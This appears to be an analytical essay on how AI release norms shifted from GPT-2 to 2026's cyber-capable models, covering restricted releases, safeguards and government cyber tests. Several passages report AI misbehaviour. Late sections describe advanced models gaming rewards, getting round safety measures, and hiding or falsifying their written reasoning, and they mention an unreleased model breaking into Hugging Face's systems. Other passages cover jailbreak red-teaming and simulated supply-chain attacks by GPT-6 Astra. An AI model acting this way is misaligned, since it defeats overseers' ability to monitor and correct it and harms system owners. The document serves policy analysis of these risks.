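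Some of this resembles AI development. Outside reviewers often depend on the developer for information, as METR did when it assessed the gpt-oss study. Developers also stop when dangers look clear, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026, but ambiguous test results are harder to act on. However, we would expect a developer that had normalised a lapse to repeat it. The best-documented lapse, the late system cards of 2025, doesn't fit that pattern well, because OpenAI has since published a card on time. The reports of shortened safety tests fit better but are harder to check.

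### Near misses read as successes

NASA's engineers saw damage on a flight that landed safely. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied how people react to a near miss, an event in which chance helped avert a failure. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

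Outcome bias could explain those ratings, but a second set of studies also examined what people chose to do next. Participants who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than participants who did not, because the risk felt lower to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules, so one can change without the other. A developer could likewise record an unchanged risk estimate and still take greater risks.

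*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined why people are often unprepared even for hazards that recur regularly, such as hurricanes. According to the researchers' summary on PreventionWeb, whether a near miss makes people complacent depends on how they interpret it. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may conclude that the city can cope and take more risks, or they may see a disaster that almost happened.

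GPT-2's release does not appear to have been a near miss, because there is no sign that luck prevented serious harm. The bias is more relevant to accidents in testing. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after it failed during internal use, as we would expect of people who saw the failure as a near-disaster. But this is one case that the company chose to publish, and developers have less reason to publicise near misses they dismissed.

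### When people stop noticing

People can also get used to a change without any accident or near miss. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly Americans stop remarking on unusual weather. The study collected 2.18 billion tweets from March 2014 to November 2016 and counted those about the weather in each county and week. It compared these counts with local temperatures, using the 1981 to 1990 average as a fixed reference.

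People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but the effect wore off. After about five years of unusual cold in a county, people no longer found it remarkable. The pattern suggests that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, and mostly against the period two to four years back. People seemed to get used to humid heat even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

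There were two possible explanations. People might have adapted, for example by buying air conditioners, so that the weather bothered them less, or they might have stopped being surprised by weather that bothered them as much as ever. Moore and colleagues tested this by measuring the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still worsened the mood after five to ten years, so they concluded that people had become used to the weather without adapting to it. They also combined their moving baseline with climate projections for a future of very high emissions. The projected warming over this century is very large relative to 1981–2010 but only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, and about a quarter of years would feel cooler than expected.

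If people looked back as far to judge AI as they do to judge the weather, someone deciding about a release in late 2026 would compare the model mainly with those of 2022 to 2024, the years of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and GPT-2 would count for little. But there is no particular reason to expect the same period for AI, since models change much faster than the climate and most people never used GPT-2.

The more useful part of the study is its method, which measures surprise separately from harm. Researchers could do the same for AI by comparing how much attention a type of misuse gets with how much damage it does. Machine-written phishing is a candidate, since it now surprises few people, but nobody has measured its damage well enough to say whether that has fallen too.

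### When threats become rarer or more common

In one set of experiments, people became stricter over time. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 coloured dots each and asked of each dot in turn whether it was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. In further studies, the same thing happened when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent or paid them to be consistent.

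The effect extended beyond colours. When threatening faces became rare in a series of 800, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical proposals became rare in a series of 240 research plans, participants acting as an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work to reduce a problem may fail to notice their own success, because they broaden their definition of the problem as it becomes rarer.

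If harm from AI stays rare, caution might seem likely to grow by itself. People would count smaller and smaller failures as safety incidents, and standards would tighten without any new evidence of danger. This would also be a shifting baseline, though critics of the AI industry usually have in mind one that loosens standards.

But the prediction depends on whether people are judging accidents or models. Accidents that cause serious harm have stayed rare, while models that would have alarmed people in 2019 have become common. In one of the seven studies, Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead of rarer, and participants became less willing to call a dot blue. If people judge models in this way, a model will have to be more alarming every year before anyone calls it dangerous. That study used only coloured dots, though, so there is less evidence for this second prediction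 than for the first.

By contrast, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in most studies, mainly of people searching images for a target, participants miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. A safety team that rarely sees a dangerous model might likewise overlook one. In their own experiments, feedback was critical to whether participants showed this effect or the opposite one. Developers get slow feedback on their release decisions, and often none. These experiments are reasons to expect that standards will drift, but we can't tell from them which way.

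### Whether AI developers have a shifting baseline

To apply the conditions from conservation to release norms, we have to ask whether capabilities changed, whether the people making release decisions changed, and whether their point of comparison changed.

Precautions did not simply weaken as models grew stronger. For example, OpenAI had many more outsiders examine GPT-4 than GPT-2. People's idea of an alarming model may have changed a lot even though developers do more testing than they did in 2019. Anyone who argues that baselines have shifted has to specify whether they mean what people find alarming or how much developers test.

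Many of the people involved have also left OpenAI. On the day it announced GPT-2, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell, who all worked on policy there, gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, published as *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. All three have since left the company. Nolan reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike left in 2024, and that OpenAI then dissolved the team they had led on the long-term risks of AI far more capable than people. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on such risks had gone.

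Turnover on this scale could cause generational amnesia, but that doesn't mean it did. Kokotajlo's figure is one former employee's estimate, and it covers researchers on long-term risk, not the people who decide about releases. Sam Altman became chief executive in 2019, during the staged release, and still held the post in March 2025. Several of those who left have also become public critics of the company, so people outside it still remember the old standard. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* reported that Brundage objected the same week OpenAI published its new account of the GPT-2 release in March 2025.

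This kind of slip is more likely at new companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and xAI were founded in 2023, so none had to decide what to do with a model like GPT-2. Their standards formed when open release of strong models was already common. Individual employees may still know the history well, and DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 shows that a young company can become more cautious.

The point of comparison has moved in some documents. AI21 Labs in 2019 and DeepSeek in 2026 both judged a model by what others had already published. Even OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 comes after the release of GPT-2 and GPT-3. But these developers stated their comparisons openly, and a company can choose a recent baseline without having forgotten the earlier one.

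The dated statements from people who took part in these decisions mostly show that they remember:

- In June 2024 Clark, by then at Anthropic, published a long essay on the decision to withhold GPT-2. In the passage quoted in *GPT2 five years on*, he explains that he has become wary of policy proposals built on a confident forecast of risk, because they tend to give regulators a lot of power that they rarely hand back.
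- In March 2025 OpenAI correctly recalled that it had held the model back for fear of malicious use, although it gave a disputed account of the thinking behind this.
- On 1 April 2025 Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, announced plans for an open language model, "our first since GPT-2", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

Clark's essay is the best example of someone recalling the old standard, reconsidering it and giving reasons. His reasons are about how to design regulation and how hard it is to get the timing of a forecast right, so they are only partly relevant to whether a text generator is dangerous.

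OpenAI's March 2025 account comes closest to a distorted memory, but we can't tell whether the company misremembered the past, interpreted it differently or wanted to make a point. Robert Trager told Nolan that the company seemed to be preparing justifications for actions that might not match its past safety standards. If he was right, the company had not forgotten those standards.

All of this evidence is anecdotal. It comes from a few prominent people, mostly at one company, who knew the public would read what they wrote. We can infer almost nothing from it about the many engineers and managers who joined the industry after ChatGPT. Nobody appears to have asked them what precautions developers took in 2019 and checked their answers against the record, as conservation researchers did when they surveyed people about birds. Until someone does, a shifting baseline is a plausible but unproven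 explanation of how release norms changed.

### Competition, revenue and national rivalry

A simpler explanation is that developers remember the old standard but commercial pressure keeps them from meeting it. Lightcap's statement fits this well. He attributed OpenAI's return to open weights to customer demand, saying start-ups and developers wanted models they could fine-tune and run on their own machines with full control of their data. These benefits are real, but they are unrelated to the dangers OpenAI cited in 2019.

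Leike was blunter when he left OpenAI in 2024. Nolan quotes him as saying that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". About six people familiar with his team told Fortune that the company never gave it the 20 percent of computing power it had promised. If they were right, OpenAI remembered its promise but used the computing power for something else. These accounts again come from people unhappy with the company, which did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

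Competition also changed OpenAI itself. In 2019 it was a research laboratory with no product built on GPT-2, so delaying the release cost it little revenue. Mowshowitz argues that the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a surge of AI spending across the industry, brought OpenAI far more capital and helped turn it into a product company. After that, OpenAI could have lost customers and investors if it had delayed a release by nine months.

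National rivalry also puts pressure on release standards. In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI listed as one risk of AI that authoritarian countries might use AGI more effectively than democratic ones and pull ahead. On this view, delay is itself dangerous, so a company can cite safety as a reason to release faster. The US government also exempts American open-weight models from its pre-release tests, which favours domestic developers, but it has not published its reasons.

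If a rival would do more harm by being ahead, a developer may be right to weigh that against the danger of releasing its own model. Anthropic made this kind of argument in February 2026 when it gave up its promise to pause, and it described that promise accurately.

Competitive pressure is a convenient explanation, though, because people can blame almost any loosening on it afterwards. It also doesn't easily explain why some companies tightened their standards while competition was fierce. In 2026, for example, OpenAI added costly monitoring of its training runs, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3.

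### How to tell forgetting from pressure

The two explanations lead to different predictions, and researchers could test most of them.

| What to look at | If people have forgotten | If they are under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| What staff think developers did in 2019 | Newcomers don't know, or veterans remember it wrongly | Most people know |
| The effect of showing them the old standard and its reasons | Some become more cautious | Little changes |
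| Private opinions about a release | People sincerely think it is normal | Some think it is too hasty but go along with it |
| When standards loosen | Gradually, as people get used to stronger models | Soon after a rival's release or when money is short |
| A binding rule that applies to every competitor | Companies see no need for it | Companies welcome it and become more cautious |

The second row would make the best experiment. Researchers could describe a new model to staff at several companies and ask what checks it needs before release. Half of the staff, chosen at random, would first read a short account of what OpenAI did in 2019 and why. If the account made people stricter, forgetting would be part of the explanation. Comparing newcomers with veterans would give weaker evidence, because the two groups also differ in age, seniority and why they chose to work in AI.

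Present evidence better supports pressure as the explanation, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. Leike's complaint matches the third row, and the companies' clauses about rivals' releases match the fourth. The fifth could be tested if Anthropic's competitors ever all had strong safeguards, because Anthropic has promised to delay its models in that case.

But when a company first speeds up its releases under pressure, its staff may still remember doing things differently. People hired later learn the faster pace as normal and may keep to it even if the pressure eases. Similarly, Mowshowitz argues that if everyone in the industry gets into the habit of releasing models the moment they are ready, the habit affects other developers' decisions too.

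Laxity was hard to separate from the effects of outside decisions even at NASA, where official investigators examined the Challenger and Columbia accidents in detail. NASA changed its safety procedures after Challenger, but some of the improvements were later lost. Vaughan notes that people usually attribute such a relapse to laxity and forgetting, as daily work takes up attention and old habits return. She thought it impossible to know how much this explained NASA's relapse, because political and budgetary decisions by the White House and Congress had also undermined the changes.

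## The return of restricted release in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because it was too good at breaking into software. Anthropic chose a restricted release, giving access only to vetted organisations that could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not offering commercially.

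### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named the arrangement Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

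Within a few weeks, Anthropic wrote, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's own developers. Every major operating system and web browser had some. Anthropic described three cases that the maintainers had already repaired:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
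- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- Several flaws in the core of Linux, used together, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

To attack a system, a hacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that what concerned Anthropic most in its own tests was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. This ability was one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted the release.

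*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave technical details of some flaws that maintainers had repaired. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but does not reveal its contents. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the details in April. Until then, outsiders must take most of the thousands of flaws on trust.

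Anthropic also wanted everyone to be able to use models of this class eventually, but first it needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, which it planned to try on a less dangerous model. This condition did not require Mythos Preview itself to be harmless, which nobody at Anthropic seemed to expect. But the company did not say how reliable the safeguards had to be, so outsiders could not check whether it had met the condition.

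Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

### One model with two levels of access

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a new model of the same class under two names. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, but only the Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

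The main safeguards on Fable 5 are classifiers. When they detect a request in one of three areas, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic listed the areas in its launch announcement:

- Cybersecurity, including exploits and other steps in an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it.
- Biology and chemistry. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer sure that this was enough, so Fable 5 passes on most requests in these fields.
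- Distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

Anthropic also has the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the classifiers interrupted fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Most of the people affected were probably doing nothing wrong. For example, if one session in 1,000 is harmful and the classifiers interrupt 40, including the harmful one, the other 39 interruptions affect legitimate users.

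An answer from Opus 4.8 is better than a refusal, but some users get the older model much more often than the average suggests. Someone who writes letters with Fable 5 may never trigger a classifier, while a biologist gets Opus 4.8 for much of a day's work. Anthropic planned to give selected biomedical researchers a version without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, in return for a reward. None succeeded, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks altogether and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. To help catch them, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days,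 including traffic from business customers.

The two levels of access have since become several. On 6 October Anthropic opened a programme with three tiers, in which security professionals apply for as much access as they need for their work. Cyber abilities that it first restricted in April were still restricted in the autumn, although the rest of the model had been on general sale for months.

### The export-control order

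On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls, with broad implications for anyone who develops or deploys AI tools.

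According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5, despite its safeguards, to identify some software flaws and in one case to show how to exploit one. The letter itself gave no details of the government's concern.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

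Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass added little marginal risk. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the one exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new and did not justify the order. The results come from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, though it also reported that government researchers had tested its safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

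The government had a case for acting before it had all the facts. A suspension is easy to reverse, and an attacker who really had unlocked a model of this class could have done a lot of damage in a few weeks. But the suspension hurt every user, and officials published no test that Anthropic could pass to have it lifted.

The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic had thus tightened its safeguards against behaviour that it considered routine defensive work. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

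An order like this works only on hosted models. No government could have recalled GLM-5.3 once Z.ai had published the weights.

Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Existing tools include weaker AI models, so the same jailbreak will get a lower score as those models improve. The comparison therefore shifts over time, as it does in DeepSeek's tiers for open-weight models.

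Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help test them. It had worked with several departments on the approach behind an executive order of 2 June, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which set up a shared clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The guidelines that followed in August made pre-release tests of closed American models voluntary. However, developers now know that the government is prepared to use export controls to stop a release.

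### OpenAI's cyber access and the Astra models

OpenAI also gave security professionals more access than it gave the public. In May it launched a programme called Daybreak, and The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* describes two of its levels. Verified defenders could use GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards for work such as analysing malware. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version, was for people who test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission, and it required stronger identity checks.

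In August OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders. Many of them had complained that the leading models refused too many of their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Safeguards help attackers when they block defenders' requests but a determined attacker can get around them, so vetted access partly corrects the safeguards' mistakes.

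Days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can either find unknown flaws and write working exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

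On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had used previously unknown flaws to break out of the protective layer of a well-secured browser and run commands on the computer underneath. It also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, compared with 78.5 percent for OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra scored 39 percent on this test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent, which is better evidence of a real advance than the perfect score.

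*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, concluded that attackers could do meaningful harm to real systems with the model, but Irregular did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. Companies have been accused of rating their models too leniently, but in this case OpenAI gave the highest rating on evidence that an outside tester had only partly reproduced.

Despite the rating, OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme got it first and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow within days. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the short wait annoyed users and that Sam Altman apologised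 for it.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version checks code for security problems and helps repair them, but refuses to write exploits, even the harmless demonstrations that defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to relax this restriction for Daybreak participants over the following weeks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had deployed broadly.

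When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Further filters and monitoring have to catch the rest. OpenAI warned that its checks could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and rated it Critical too. Its public version also runs with cyber safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore reached much the same norm in different ways. The public gets the strongest released model without its most dangerous abilities, and vetted professionals can apply for access to those abilities.

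### Government tests from April to December

The companies' own results are easier to believe because the UK's AI Security Institute tested the same models. It uses simulated networks in which a model has to break into one computer after another without help. The first, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system. Zero Energy, which the institute built later, is a better-secured company network with no deliberately planted way in.

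| Reported in 2026 | Model | Network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Within weeks | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
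| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because the test networks had no defenders and the tests did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

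OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close to Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of the expert exercises, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. This lead of under three points means little, because the institute's April report had put Mythos Preview's score more than four points higher. Ten attempts at a network are also too few to distinguish a model that succeeds twice from one that succeeds three times.

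The institute then tested the newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to its partners. It became the first model to complete both networks, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

In September the institute published results from simulations of how GPT-6 Astra behaves. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model invented false identities and slipped harmful code into mock open-source software. It did not touch any real system.

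The December tests were much harder than those in April. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both models found ways into the range that the institute had not put there. The institute described this as a rapid advance since April. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

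The result has several limits. A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, nobody was defending the network, and 12 successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate of about 78 percent. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what an attacker could do after defeating them or stealing the weights. It provides little evidence about what an ordinary customer could do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

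### Whether Mythos Preview was hype

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, as others had accused OpenAI in 2019. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

The most telling objection came from the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily checked programs. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

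Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the two halves of an attack. To judge how well models write exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and others had relied on tests where both models scored nearly full marks.

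The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded about 2.4 times as many serious flaws in April as in an average month of 2025, and 3.6 times as many in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million worth of computing to look for them, and older models with the same budget might also have found many, as the curl result suggests. Mythos Preview's advantage may have been that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered, which saves defenders a lot of time.

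Several companies that used the model thought it was a serious advance. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that Mythos Preview and similar models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Both companies were Glasswing partners or users, so they had some reason to speak well of the model.

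Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities were not just hype. If everyone had access to them, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. This is the best argument for the restriction because it holds even if the model is not better at everything. A model that turns known flaws into attacks is dangerous until users install the fixes.

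The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release does not refute this. OpenAI also limited that model's cyber abilities and vetted the people who wanted fuller access to them, so the outcome reflects the safeguards as well as the model. An equally capable model with open weights would be a better test.

Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for a limited release. Partners would have to pay once their free use ran out, and in June the company planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks because it was worried about computing capacity. It did not give capacity as a reason for restricting Mythos Preview. The institute's tests and the repaired flaws are evidence of danger regardless of the company's motives.

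### Mythos Preview and GPT-2

In both 2019 and 2026, a developer announced a strong model, withheld it for fear of misuse and was accused of hype. The two cases were otherwise less alike than the headlines suggested.

| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger at the time | Sample texts and a list of possible misuses | Thousands of flaws in real software, and outside tests |
| Type of harm | Cheaper disinformation, spam, phishing and impersonation | Break-ins to computer systems |
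| Early access | Four research partners | About 50 organisations, later about 200 |
| Delay before wider release | Nine months | Nine weeks, for a newer model of the same class |
| What the public then got | The full weights | Hosted access with cyber abilities blocked |
| Replication | Two students matched it in six months, with computing worth about $50,000 | A leading competitor came close within weeks |

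Anthropic had much better evidence for restricting its model in 2026 than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI could show that GPT-2 wrote plausible text, but not that it would harm anyone, and the partners' studies came later. In 2026 maintainers could confirm and repair flaws in their own software, and a government institute tested Anthropic's model within days or weeks of the announcement.

Delaying release also makes more sense for software flaws than for fake news, which, as EFF objected in 2019, has no vendor to warn and no repair to wait for. Anthropic could tell the maintainers about a flaw, wait for the repair and publish the details afterwards, as security researchers have done for decades. The results of the delay can be counted, but the count should be of flaws repaired rather than the 10,000 found. Even a repair protects only those who install it, as became clear when GLM-5.3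 was used to turn published fixes for Firefox into attacks.

In 2019 Jeremy Howard worried that withholding GPT-2 would keep it from many defenders but few serious attackers. Project Glasswing partly addressed this concern by giving defenders the model first. But Anthropic chose which defenders got access, and most were large organisations. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access, while a hospital or a small firm had to rely on its suppliers to find and repair flaws in its software.

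Students with donated computing could match GPT-2, but only a company with its own frontier model could approach Mythos Preview so quickly. The restriction on Mythos Preview was therefore more useful than OpenAI's in 2019, because the competitor was also restricting cyber access and an ordinary criminal still could not get the abilities from either company. That advantage will not last if open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by only months. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on one cyber test, CyberGym, in August, though Epoch AI considers the test too nearly saturated to tell strong models apart.

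The delays fell from nine months for GPT-2 to nine weeks for Mythos Preview and four for GPT-6 Astra, but they are not directly comparable. OpenAI spent the nine months watching for misuse and letting others study the smaller models, and then gave up all control. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic spent the time building safeguards, and they can still withdraw access. If Fable 5 proves more dangerous than Anthropic thinks, Anthropic can switch it off, as it did on 12 June.

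### Models that may never be released

By November, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that safeguards would be enough for the next models. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told Mills (2026), for *AI employees sound alarm*, that both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. An Anthropic mathematician had just used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years.

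In November the employees were worried about what the models themselves would do, whereas Project Glasswing stemmed from Anthropic's fear in April of what other people would do with Mythos Preview. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, which can include getting round safety measures. Developers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to the employees, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

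One proposal was for companies to stop releasing frontier models but still sell products built with them for science, mathematics or business. Some wanted to go further and stop training new models, while others thought researchers could solve the problem. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Altman had also praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

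Anthropic's reply is correct about the danger the employees described. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased, so a ban on public release would not have prevented the break-in. Keeping a model inside a company does protect against criminals who would misuse it, provided nobody steals the weights. But outsiders then cannot study the model unless the company gives them access, and the company alone decides who benefits. EFF had a milder version of this worry in 2019, fearing that private companies would treat the handling of GPT-2 as permission to stop sharing their research.

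The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common their view is at companies with thousands of employees. But on 30 November, six days after Mills's article, Anthropic acted on similar concerns and paused the general release of new advanced models. Such a pause does not by itself determine how Anthropic uses those models internally.

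## Tests that separate learning from a shifted baseline

Most of the disputed changes since 2019 loosened a standard, unlike Anthropic's pause in November 2026, which tightened one. For each loosening, we can ask whether the developer had learned something about the danger or had only got used to stronger models. Papworth and colleagues require evidence of both a real change and a changed perception of it before they call something a shifting baseline. The six tests below apply a similar requirement to release decisions.

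### Six tests and how they can mislead

| Test | If the developer learned something | If its baseline shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did it state its conditions for relaxing in advance? | It relaxes once it has met them | It finds its reasons afterwards |
| 2. Do the old criteria, applied unchanged to the new model, give the new verdict? | Yes, because the facts are different | No, only newer criteria do |
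| 3. Does caution rise when the evidence gets worse? | Yes | No, it keeps falling |
| 4. Does the relaxation stay within the danger that someone studied? | Yes | No, it spreads to other dangers |
| 5. Would people have accepted the whole change if someone had proposed it at once? | Yes, given all the evidence | No, although they accepted each step |
| 6. Do changes follow new evidence or rivals' releases? | New evidence | Rivals' releases, which change what seems normal |

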